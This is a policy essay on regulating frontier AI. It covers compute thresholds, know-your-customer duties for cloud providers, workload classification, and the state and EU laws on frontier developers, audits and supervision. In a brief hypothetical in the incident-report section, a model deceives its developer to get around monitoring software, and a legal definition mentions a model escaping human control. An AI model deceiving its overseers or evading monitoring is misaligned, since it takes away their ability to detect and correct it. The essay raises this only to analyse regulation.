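Supporters of training-compute thresholds favour them because the alternatives are harder to use early on: regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after training and count its users only after release. Compute thresholds are also hard to evade, since a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold exempts most small companies and university researchers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP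 cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25.

They propose using the threshold as a first filter. A developer above it would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which further safeguards it needed. A few precautions, such as protecting the trained model from theft, could apply from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. EU law already filters online platforms in a similar way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

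This is a good answer to the complaint that nothing special happens at 10^26 operations. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests. The answer is weaker for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the filter doesn't flag it for testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this second error is already happening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned to work through a problem before answering. It learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the software adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models also do better with more computing power for each answer, but a training threshold does not count the computing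 power used to answer.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators would also lose some foresight if more progress came from methods other than ever larger training runs. Large runs are fairly easy to track, and scaling laws give a rough forecast of what the next model will be able to do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds. The thresholds should therefore continue to cover the leading models, and the models they miss will mostly be smaller ones that perform unusually well for their size.

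### What counts as training

Before applying a threshold, the regulator has to decide which operations count toward it. Pretraining, the main training run on a very large body of data, clearly counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder cases.

Developers use compute to generate synthetic data for new models with existing ones. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, repeating some of the work. Developers also try new techniques that they later abandon. Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). A future model might keep learning from its users, in which case almost everything it does could count as training.

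Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used for pretraining toward a training threshold. A recital to the EU AI Act (part of the law's explanatory introduction) would also include compute used for synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release.

Suppose a developer rents the 100,000-chip cluster for 66 days. It spends 24 days on successful pretraining, 5 on reinforcement learning, 3 on generating synthetic data, and 4 on work that is abandoned or lost to crashes. For the remaining 30 days, the model serves users and keeps learning from them. To keep the arithmetic simple, utilisation is 40% throughout.

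| What the rule counts | Days | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 24 | 8.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 29 | 1.00 × 10^26 | Just |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 32 | 1.11 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus failed and abandoned work | 36 | 1.24 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus learning in use | 66 | 2.28 × 10^26 | Yes |

The first row follows Heim and Koessler, and the third roughly follows the EU recital. The choice between them would determine whether a threshold of 10^26 covered this model. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover it either way, because the developer would pass that threshold on the third day of pretraining.

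Heim and Koessler think exactly how compute is counted matters little as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth would make up the difference between 24 and 32 days' work in about two and a half months. A company at the frontier would therefore exceed the threshold with its next model under either counting method. But a company that wanted to stay just below the threshold could do so for much longer by choosing which work to call training.

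Their reasons for leaving out post-training have also weakened. One was that it used little compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of a model's training budget, and many observers expected the share to rise. If it reached half, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss half the training compute.

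Another reason still holds. Many companies fine-tune models that others trained, and measuring every altered version would bring a large number of them under the rule. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by counting everything the original developer does up to the model's first release and nothing that other companies do later. It would still have to decide how to treat models that learn while in use.

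The hardest case on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list concerns AI systems that do AI research. A model above the threshold might discover a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A regulator could treat the new model as covered because of where its design came from, but would then have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to the first model and how much to human researchers.

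Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states will answer these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and exempt in another, and that regulators will spend scarce time auditing how companies count. These are real problems, though a single national definition would remove the conflict between states.

### One customer in a know-your-customer scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power find out who their customers are, much as banks must do to make money laundering harder. The government would set a threshold in total operations, starting at roughly the amount used for the leading models of the time, and revise it regularly.

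Suppose the threshold is 10^26 and a company asks to rent all 100,000 chips for a month. An order this large normally goes through the provider's sales team, so the checks can begin before the company uses any chips. The company supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors and board members. It also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider collects each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, then checks the information against government registers.

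The customer must also say in general terms what it wants the chips for. If it plans to sublet some of them, the provider may have to investigate the subtenants too.

Next, the provider compares the customer with the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on a US sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. If the customer matches the profile, the provider reports the customer to the government. Otherwise the provider keeps the records but makes no report, even though the customer is above the threshold, so the government would not automatically get a list of every frontier training run.

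Once the rental begins, the provider adds up chip-hours, which it needs for billing anyway. The cluster uses 2.4 million chip-hours a day. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so the customer would reach the threshold on day 29. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on days 15 and 24. If the provider had not completed its checks by day 29, it would cut off access.

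This customer would have passed the checks before the first day. The warnings are for customers who start small and keep extending their contracts. Egan and Heim expect few such customers, since most need either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The running total depends on what the provider assumes about utilisation. A provider that assumed the chips always ran at peak speed would record this customer as reaching 10^26 on day 12. The count also includes experiments and repeated attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute used in the training itself, so some customers will pass the threshold without any single run that large. That matters little if the only result is an identity check, but it would matter much more if passing the threshold required a licence.

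The provider would keep watching for changes in the customer's use during the rental. If the customer had said it would serve a chatbot but its pattern of use looked like training, the provider could ask for an explanation. If the government found a violation, it could order the provider to suspend the service. This power to suspend is an advantage over export controls, because an exporter cannot switch off a chip it has already sold.

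Experience in finance suggests that such a scheme needs enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Compliance can also be expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect much lower costs for compute, because only a few customers of a few large providers would meet the threshold.

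A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is harder to apply to the companies at the frontier. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which accounted for about half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, mostly use chips that belong to their own corporate groups, so these groups would have to check themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, but some of the providers that would check them are also their investors.

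Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the duties should also cover internal use. They note that a provider and developer with shared financial interests have an unusually strong reason to agree on false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. Without such measures, a KYC scheme would be much better at finding an unknown company that rents a large cluster than at checking the best-known developers.

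### Large clusters and foreign customers

The US government began to impose duties of this kind in 2023, through the now revoked Executive Order 14110. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed of more than 10^20 operations a second and internal network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. With suitable links, the example cluster would have been exactly at that line:

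100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second.

As Heim and colleagues acknowledge, the reporting duty would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training. A cluster with half the threshold capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second would have been exempt, although at 40% utilisation it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

The order also required providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics said this would harm privacy and American cloud companies without doing much to prevent cyberattacks. The order required American developers to report their own large training runs but included no procedure for checking those reports.

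US policy has since focused on Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud. At the start of 2026, BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to the law-firm article *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). On 12 January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change the law.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, as it does for exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. It sets no compute threshold and lists no identity checks. The department would have to write those rules itself and keep two congressional committees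 informed, but would not need their approval.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The bill had not passed the Senate by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The annual defence bill may still achieve part of the bill's purpose, since the AI Overwatch Act reportedly now includes provisions on remote access.

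Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued its November rule, which sets licensing requirements and obliges some overseas data centres to identify their end users. The duty to identify users applies to data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This is close to a KYC duty, but it depends on the customer's country, so it does not cover American developers.

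The bill would still help BIS. The existing export-control statute does not explicitly mention remote access, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick points out in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), so a company might challenge the November rule by arguing that BIS exceeded its powers. Nvidia is already preparing its customers for stricter controls. According to a CNBC report summarised by ABP Live, it has indicated that it will not sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies.

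### Recognising a training run

Workload classification is an attempt to infer what a customer is doing from measurements of the hardware, without looking at the customer's code or data. Identity checks and chip-hours don't provide this information. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of data exchange between the chips and little data entering or leaving the cluster. A chatbot service, by contrast, communicates constantly with the outside world.

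A provider can write simple rules based on these features, or train a machine-learning classifier on labelled examples. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and Chen, 2022) introduced a labelled set of monitoring records from a computing cluster at MIT, intended to help data centres allocate resources rather than to regulate AI. Classifiers trained on the MIT data later reached 95% accuracy, a figure that now appears often in discussions of AI regulation.

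The 95% figure is for distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, not for spotting a frontier training run among everything else that a cloud company's customers do. Heim and colleagues note that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Nobody running these jobs was trying to hide anything. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying deliberately disguised workloads as an unsolved problem, and in April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers can withstand such disguise.

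Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Assume that 1% of jobs are frontier training, that the classifier misses 5% of these, and that it wrongly flags 5% of all other jobs. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, and nobody has measured them for frontier training. Out of 10,000 jobs, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
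|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other jobs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged jobs, or about 16%, are frontier training. If the provider reported every flag to the government, about five out of six reports would concern customers who weren't doing frontier training. At a large cloud company, frontier training probably makes up far less than 1% of all jobs, so an even larger share of reports would be false.

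The provider can improve these odds by looking only at customers with enough chips for a frontier run. If 30% of the jobs in that group were frontier training and the error rates stayed the same, about 89% of the flagged jobs would be frontier training. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter. They also recommend asking large customers to declare what they are running, using the classifier to check the declarations, and investigating doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

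Recent research has begun to test declarations directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of processor used in most AI chips. The researchers divide the record into five-second windows and calculate 25 features of the signal in each. One detector uses labelled examples of training to separate first AI from other work, then training from inference. Another learns without any examples of training, so it does not depend on knowing in advance what a hidden training run looks like. That could help against a customer who disguises training in a new way, but a single processor is a much simpler case than a data centre.

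A single electricity meter in a data centre may record many jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as one dominant training run alongside smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The detector has to distinguish this mix from one in which inference replaces the dominant run. Training repeats the same sequence of calculations at every step, so its power use has a regular rhythm, but the smaller training jobs have rhythms in the same range. An inspector could therefore find signs of training in a data centre where no single run is large enough to matter.

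### Privacy and billing records

Developers keep their training methods secret, and cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code or data. Some sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of the hardware so that the provider cannot see either. A law requiring providers to inspect workloads would force them to break that promise, and could drive customers to providers in countries with weaker rules.

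Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would not need this access. The provider already knows which chips a customer rents, for how long and how they are connected, because it needs this information to fulfil the order and send the bill. Heim and colleagues add that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify billing data. Ansari rates the use of such records as deployable today, though they cover only one provider at a time and leave out companies that own their chips.

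The reply is convincing for identity checks and running totals. Billing records can show that a customer rented enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The provider can then ask what the customer did with it, but cannot use those records to confirm the answer.

To tell training a model from running a chatbot, the provider needs to measure chip activity, memory use or network traffic. Many providers already collect some of these measurements to keep their systems running, but the more detailed ones could reveal something about a customer's data or methods. The KYC checks also create a new store of personal information, including the home addresses of company owners.

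Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could order a provider to hand over the data it holds. Heim and colleagues note that US surveillance orders in 2022 gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share only some of the information with the US government.

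Confidential computing may eventually help regulators as well as customers. The protected hardware could produce a signed statement about one property of a workload, such as how much compute it used or whether it included a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 already includes such hardware. In 2024, however, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial data centres, and that methods for verifying training were less developed than those for auditing finished models.

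## Safety rules for large developers

A compute provider's records do not show whether a developer tests its models, vets its staff or protects its trained models from theft. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to address and report on such matters, and all four decide which companies to cover partly by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators should use company size instead.

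### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare their proposal with two alternatives. Model-based rules, such as SB 1047, apply when a model has a certain property. Use-based rules apply to people and businesses that use AI for certain purposes, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue against export licences or other controls on chips, so a government could accept their whole argument and keep those controls.

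Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. These documents would also have done little about the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan most. If training has made a model deceptive, the businesses that use it can hardly detect the problem, let alone correct it.

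A legislature could instead write a law that applies once a model shows a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Developers could then avoid the law by not looking for such tendencies. This would be a bad incentive because the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

Their own proposal has three premises: many serious risks come from what a company does as a whole, companies change more slowly than models, and a high spending threshold spares small companies. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

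### Risks that no single model explains

Suppose a developer discovers a much better way to train models but guards the secret badly, and a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. A rule about the properties of the developer's models would not have prevented this, because the secret is not a model. Nor would such a rule prevent a new employee whom the developer failed to vet from sabotaging its safety systems.

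Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model can work independently on long tasks but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Someone who combined the two could do things that neither model makes possible alone. Compute thresholds could similarly miss a system of several hundred small models working in parallel, since each model may fall below the threshold.

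These examples make a good case for duties that cover the whole company, but they do not show that the company's characteristics must also determine whether those duties apply. A law could apply to any developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate that developer's security, staffing and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the same benefits, and call it a possible intermediate step.

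*California SB 53* (2025) goes some way in this direction. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, how they protect unreleased models from insiders and outsiders, and how they make sure staff follow these procedures. But it does not mention algorithmic secrets, and the procedures concern only models above the compute threshold, so the weaker model in the biological example might escape attention.

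### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and medicine. A drug on the market stays the same whatever its maker does, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, which is one reason regulators supervise the bank. AI developers alter their models after release, combine them and connect them to new software, so they look more like banks.

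Developers change their models so often that it is hard to say when they have released a new one. SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it leaves developers to decide which modifications are substantial and to explain their method in their safety frameworks. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, and report major decisions between those dates. This would reduce the problem of definition, but somebody would still have to judge which decisions were major.

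Spending thresholds also go out of date. If a company now spends $100 million a year on AI research and doubles that every year, close to the recent pace of the largest chip owners, it will pass $1 billion in a little over three years. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about 20 months. On these assumptions, a compute threshold goes out of date about twice as fast as a spending threshold, but legislators would have to revise both.

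A spending threshold also leads to arguments about what to count. The sample statute covers research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Google and Meta would have to separate this from research on advertising and recommendations, some of which uses the same chips and staff. These arguments would rarely matter for the leading developers, because none of them is likely to be near the threshold. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, even the smallest of the five uses chips worth over $12 billion.

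### Small, efficient and pre-revenue developers

Compute thresholds are also meant to spare small companies. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in Transformer, argues that many start-ups could not afford the alternative, which is to test every new model for dangerous abilities.

That is a good reply to critics who want to measure every model's risks directly. It is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose filter would also spare start-ups. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, so a company could have paid for ten in a year and spent another $300 million on salaries and other expenses before reaching the $1 billion threshold. The spending threshold would therefore probably cover fewer companies than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

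Transformer's more relevant argument is that the money spent on a model is a poorer guide to its performance than the compute used to train it. Total research spending is an even poorer guide because it includes salaries, failed projects and products that are never released.

A spending threshold could also miss a company whose much better training method let it build a dangerous model for a few hundred million dollars. Compute thresholds have the same gap, because an efficient developer uses less computing power as well as less money. If the method cut the compute needed from 5 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, the company would also fall below California's compute threshold.

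Spending is a better measure than revenue for companies that do their most important work before they have customers. A start-up might raise billions of dollars from investors, spend $2 billion a year on research and sell nothing. It would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. Under SB 53, which uses revenue to measure a company's size, it would escape most of the duties however powerful its models were.

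Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about a future in which many companies can build models that help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, though they think governments would still need special rules for the companies at the frontier. California's legislators similarly warned in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

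### Four laws compared

SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combine a compute trigger with a company-size trigger. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other important changes. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a small developer owned by a large company counts as large.

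New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act used compute to decide which developers were large. The amendments use California's revenue threshold instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

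Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the other two. The EU's rules apply regardless of company size, and the European Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Duty-holder | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
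|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety framework, reports on new models and internal use, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
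| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Modelled on California and New York | Large frontier developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training above 10^25 FLOP | The model's developer | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

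The EU figure, from Article 101 of the AI Act, is much larger than the American ones for any big company. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The California Legislature cut that maximum from $10 million in late amendments, and New York's amendments reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. An American fine would embarrass a leading developer but hardly affect its budget, unless a court found many separate violations.

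In California and New York, the clauses that set these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The start-up with no revenue would still have to publish basic information about its models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state could not fine it under those clauses for breaking these rules.

California requires developers to publish their reports, whereas the EU requires them to disclose information directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Researchers, journalists and competitors can check published reports for mistakes. A regulator can ask for more sensitive details because it does not have to publish them.

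The three state laws are similar enough that lawyers already treat them as a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the leading developers will operate their models in these states as well as the rest of the country.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

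The government therefore cannot use the accord to fine a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings. State law might make some of the accord's commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework. If a company added the accord's commitments on frontier models to that framework, which it is not obliged to do, the state could penalise it for breaking them.

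### Safety frameworks and incident reports

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it finds and manages catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

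The developer publishes a safety framework online and reviews it every year. In the framework, it sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explains how it tests for them, what precautions it will take and how it will review them before release. When it releases a model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

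The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security, but it must describe what it has removed and keep the full version for five years. It may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can face a penalty for breaking its own promises, which gives it some reason to promise little.

Incident reports are due sooner. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March 2028 that a model has been deceiving the company to get around its monitoring software, and that this happened outside any test designed to provoke it. If the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to California by 16 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March, because New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a company 72 hours after it has good reason to believe an incident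 has occurred. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also describes a 72-hour limit. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states require a report within 24 hours.

California and New York define incidents narrowly. If thieves copied a developer's most powerful model, the theft would not count as an incident until it led to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. This omission is strange, because the same laws require developers to explain how they protect their models. An early report could help the authorities act before the thieves used the model.

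New York has also created an office for these laws within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, and large developers will share its costs. These developers must file a statement of ownership and contact details before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes.

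### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor's report must describe any failures and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting towards verification.

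An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, but the final law does not. The audits would have started in 2030 because the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has set a start date of 2028, and it is unclear whether enough qualified auditors will exist by then.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between auditing whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and auditing whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). Illinois requires a compliance audit. A developer with limited tests and lenient danger thresholds could pass such an audit by doing what it had promised.

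Under ARI's plan, the federal government would set minimum standards for frameworks and raise them over time. Government staff would do all the checking at first because ARI sees no healthy market for independent auditors yet. Private auditors could later take over some compliance checks, but the government would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

### Continuous supervision

An annual audit can miss a problem that develops and causes harm between visits. Supervisors of the largest banks therefore work with the same company all year. They receive daily, weekly and monthly reports, meet managers, question staff and examine selected subjects more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by giving its resident inspectors offices at the power plants.

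ARI proposes assigning a standing government team to each large AI developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks. The team would examine the company's safety practices and might discover that it had skipped some of its tests. Other government specialists would test the company's models. If they found that a model had passed a danger threshold, they could check whether the company had taken the precautions it promised.

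The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Because the plan uses spending where the states use revenue, it would include a start-up with no customers if its model were large enough.

ARI would also require each company to report quarterly on how far it has automated its own AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model, a power with nothing comparable in the state laws described above. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

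The number of supervisors would be manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same staffing for each of the five leading AI developers would require 75 to 100 people. Most could work from government offices, though they might have to test unreleased models on a company's premises to limit the risk of theft. Recruiting people who understand frontier models would be harder, because they can earn far more from the companies they would supervise. ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory.

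Bank supervisors also have established measures of a bank's health, but AI researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's safety. An examiner could confirm that a company had run its tests without knowing whether they were the right ones. This is a reason to give supervisors wide access and some freedom of judgement, but it also means their judgement would sometimes be wrong.

### A self-regulatory body

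A self-regulatory body would let the industry write and enforce its own rules under government oversight. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) uses the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as its model. Every US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or ban them from the business. Members can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, and then to the courts.

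Thomas thinks that competition discourages AI developers from taking enough care. A company that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to a less careful rival. If every large developer had to follow the same rules, following them would not put any developer at a disadvantage. Competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree on safety standards among themselves, so Congress would have to authorise such an agreement.

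Under his proposal, Congress would require developers above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join the body, and would create a new agency to supervise it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American developer except xAI, could serve as the body. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The agency would approve major rules. The body could make minor changes immediately, such as to the details of a test, but the agency could later reverse them.

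In one of his examples, a new model scores above a set level on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The developer would have to complete further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. Suspension would cost a leading developer much more than the fines in the state laws, so it would be a better deterrent.

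California's SB 813, which was still a bill when Thomas wrote, shares parts of this design. It would license private organisations to verify AI companies and give those companies some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to release models quickly could stay out. Thomas also objects that the AI companies, which know the technology best, would have no direct part in setting the standards, though critics of self-regulation would see that as an advantage.

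### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulators come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Officials may hope for well-paid jobs at the companies, or may spend so long with company staff that they adopt the staff's view of what is reasonable. Continuous supervision increases both dangers because it keeps the same people together for years and gives officials wide discretion. An auditor has a more direct conflict of interest if the developer can choose a different one the next year. In a self-regulatory body, the industry helps write the rules from the start.

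Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would move some of that influence into a public process. He doubts that large developers could use safety rules to keep out competitors, since following the rules would add little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs. He also argues that government officials and the public could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

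The small membership is also the weakest part of his case, as he partly acknowledges. Each company would be rich and politically important, and most experts on frontier models have ties to at least one of them. If 12 members each had a seat on the board, an independent majority would require at least 13 other directors. The SEC requires such a majority at FINRA, but FINRA can choose from a large financial industry with many retired executives, academics and former officials.

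Finance also provides a warning about letting competitors cooperate. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory body had not stopped them. The SEC later required more outsiders, including members of the public, on the boards of such bodies. Thomas treats this as a lesson that a new body could adopt from the start. That is fair, but in finance the change took a scandal and a determined government agency.

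ARI's plan gives the industry less control. Where private auditors replace government examiners, a developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Government staff would still do some of the examinations, so they could compare their findings with the auditors' and keep the skills to notice when an auditor is too lenient. These precautions would not protect the government's own examiners from capture. An agency could reduce that risk by moving examiners between companies every few years and restricting the jobs they may take after leaving the agency, but with each move it would lose some of the knowledge that makes continuous supervision useful.

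## Capital, reserves and insurance for developers

The fines in the American state laws are too small to matter to a leading developer, while the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything it owns. Several writers have therefore proposed financial requirements for AI developers, modelled on those for banks, nuclear operators and drivers. No jurisdiction appears to have adopted one. Mandatory liability insurance was still only a proposal in July 2026, when Weil argued for it in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

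### Firms that cannot pay

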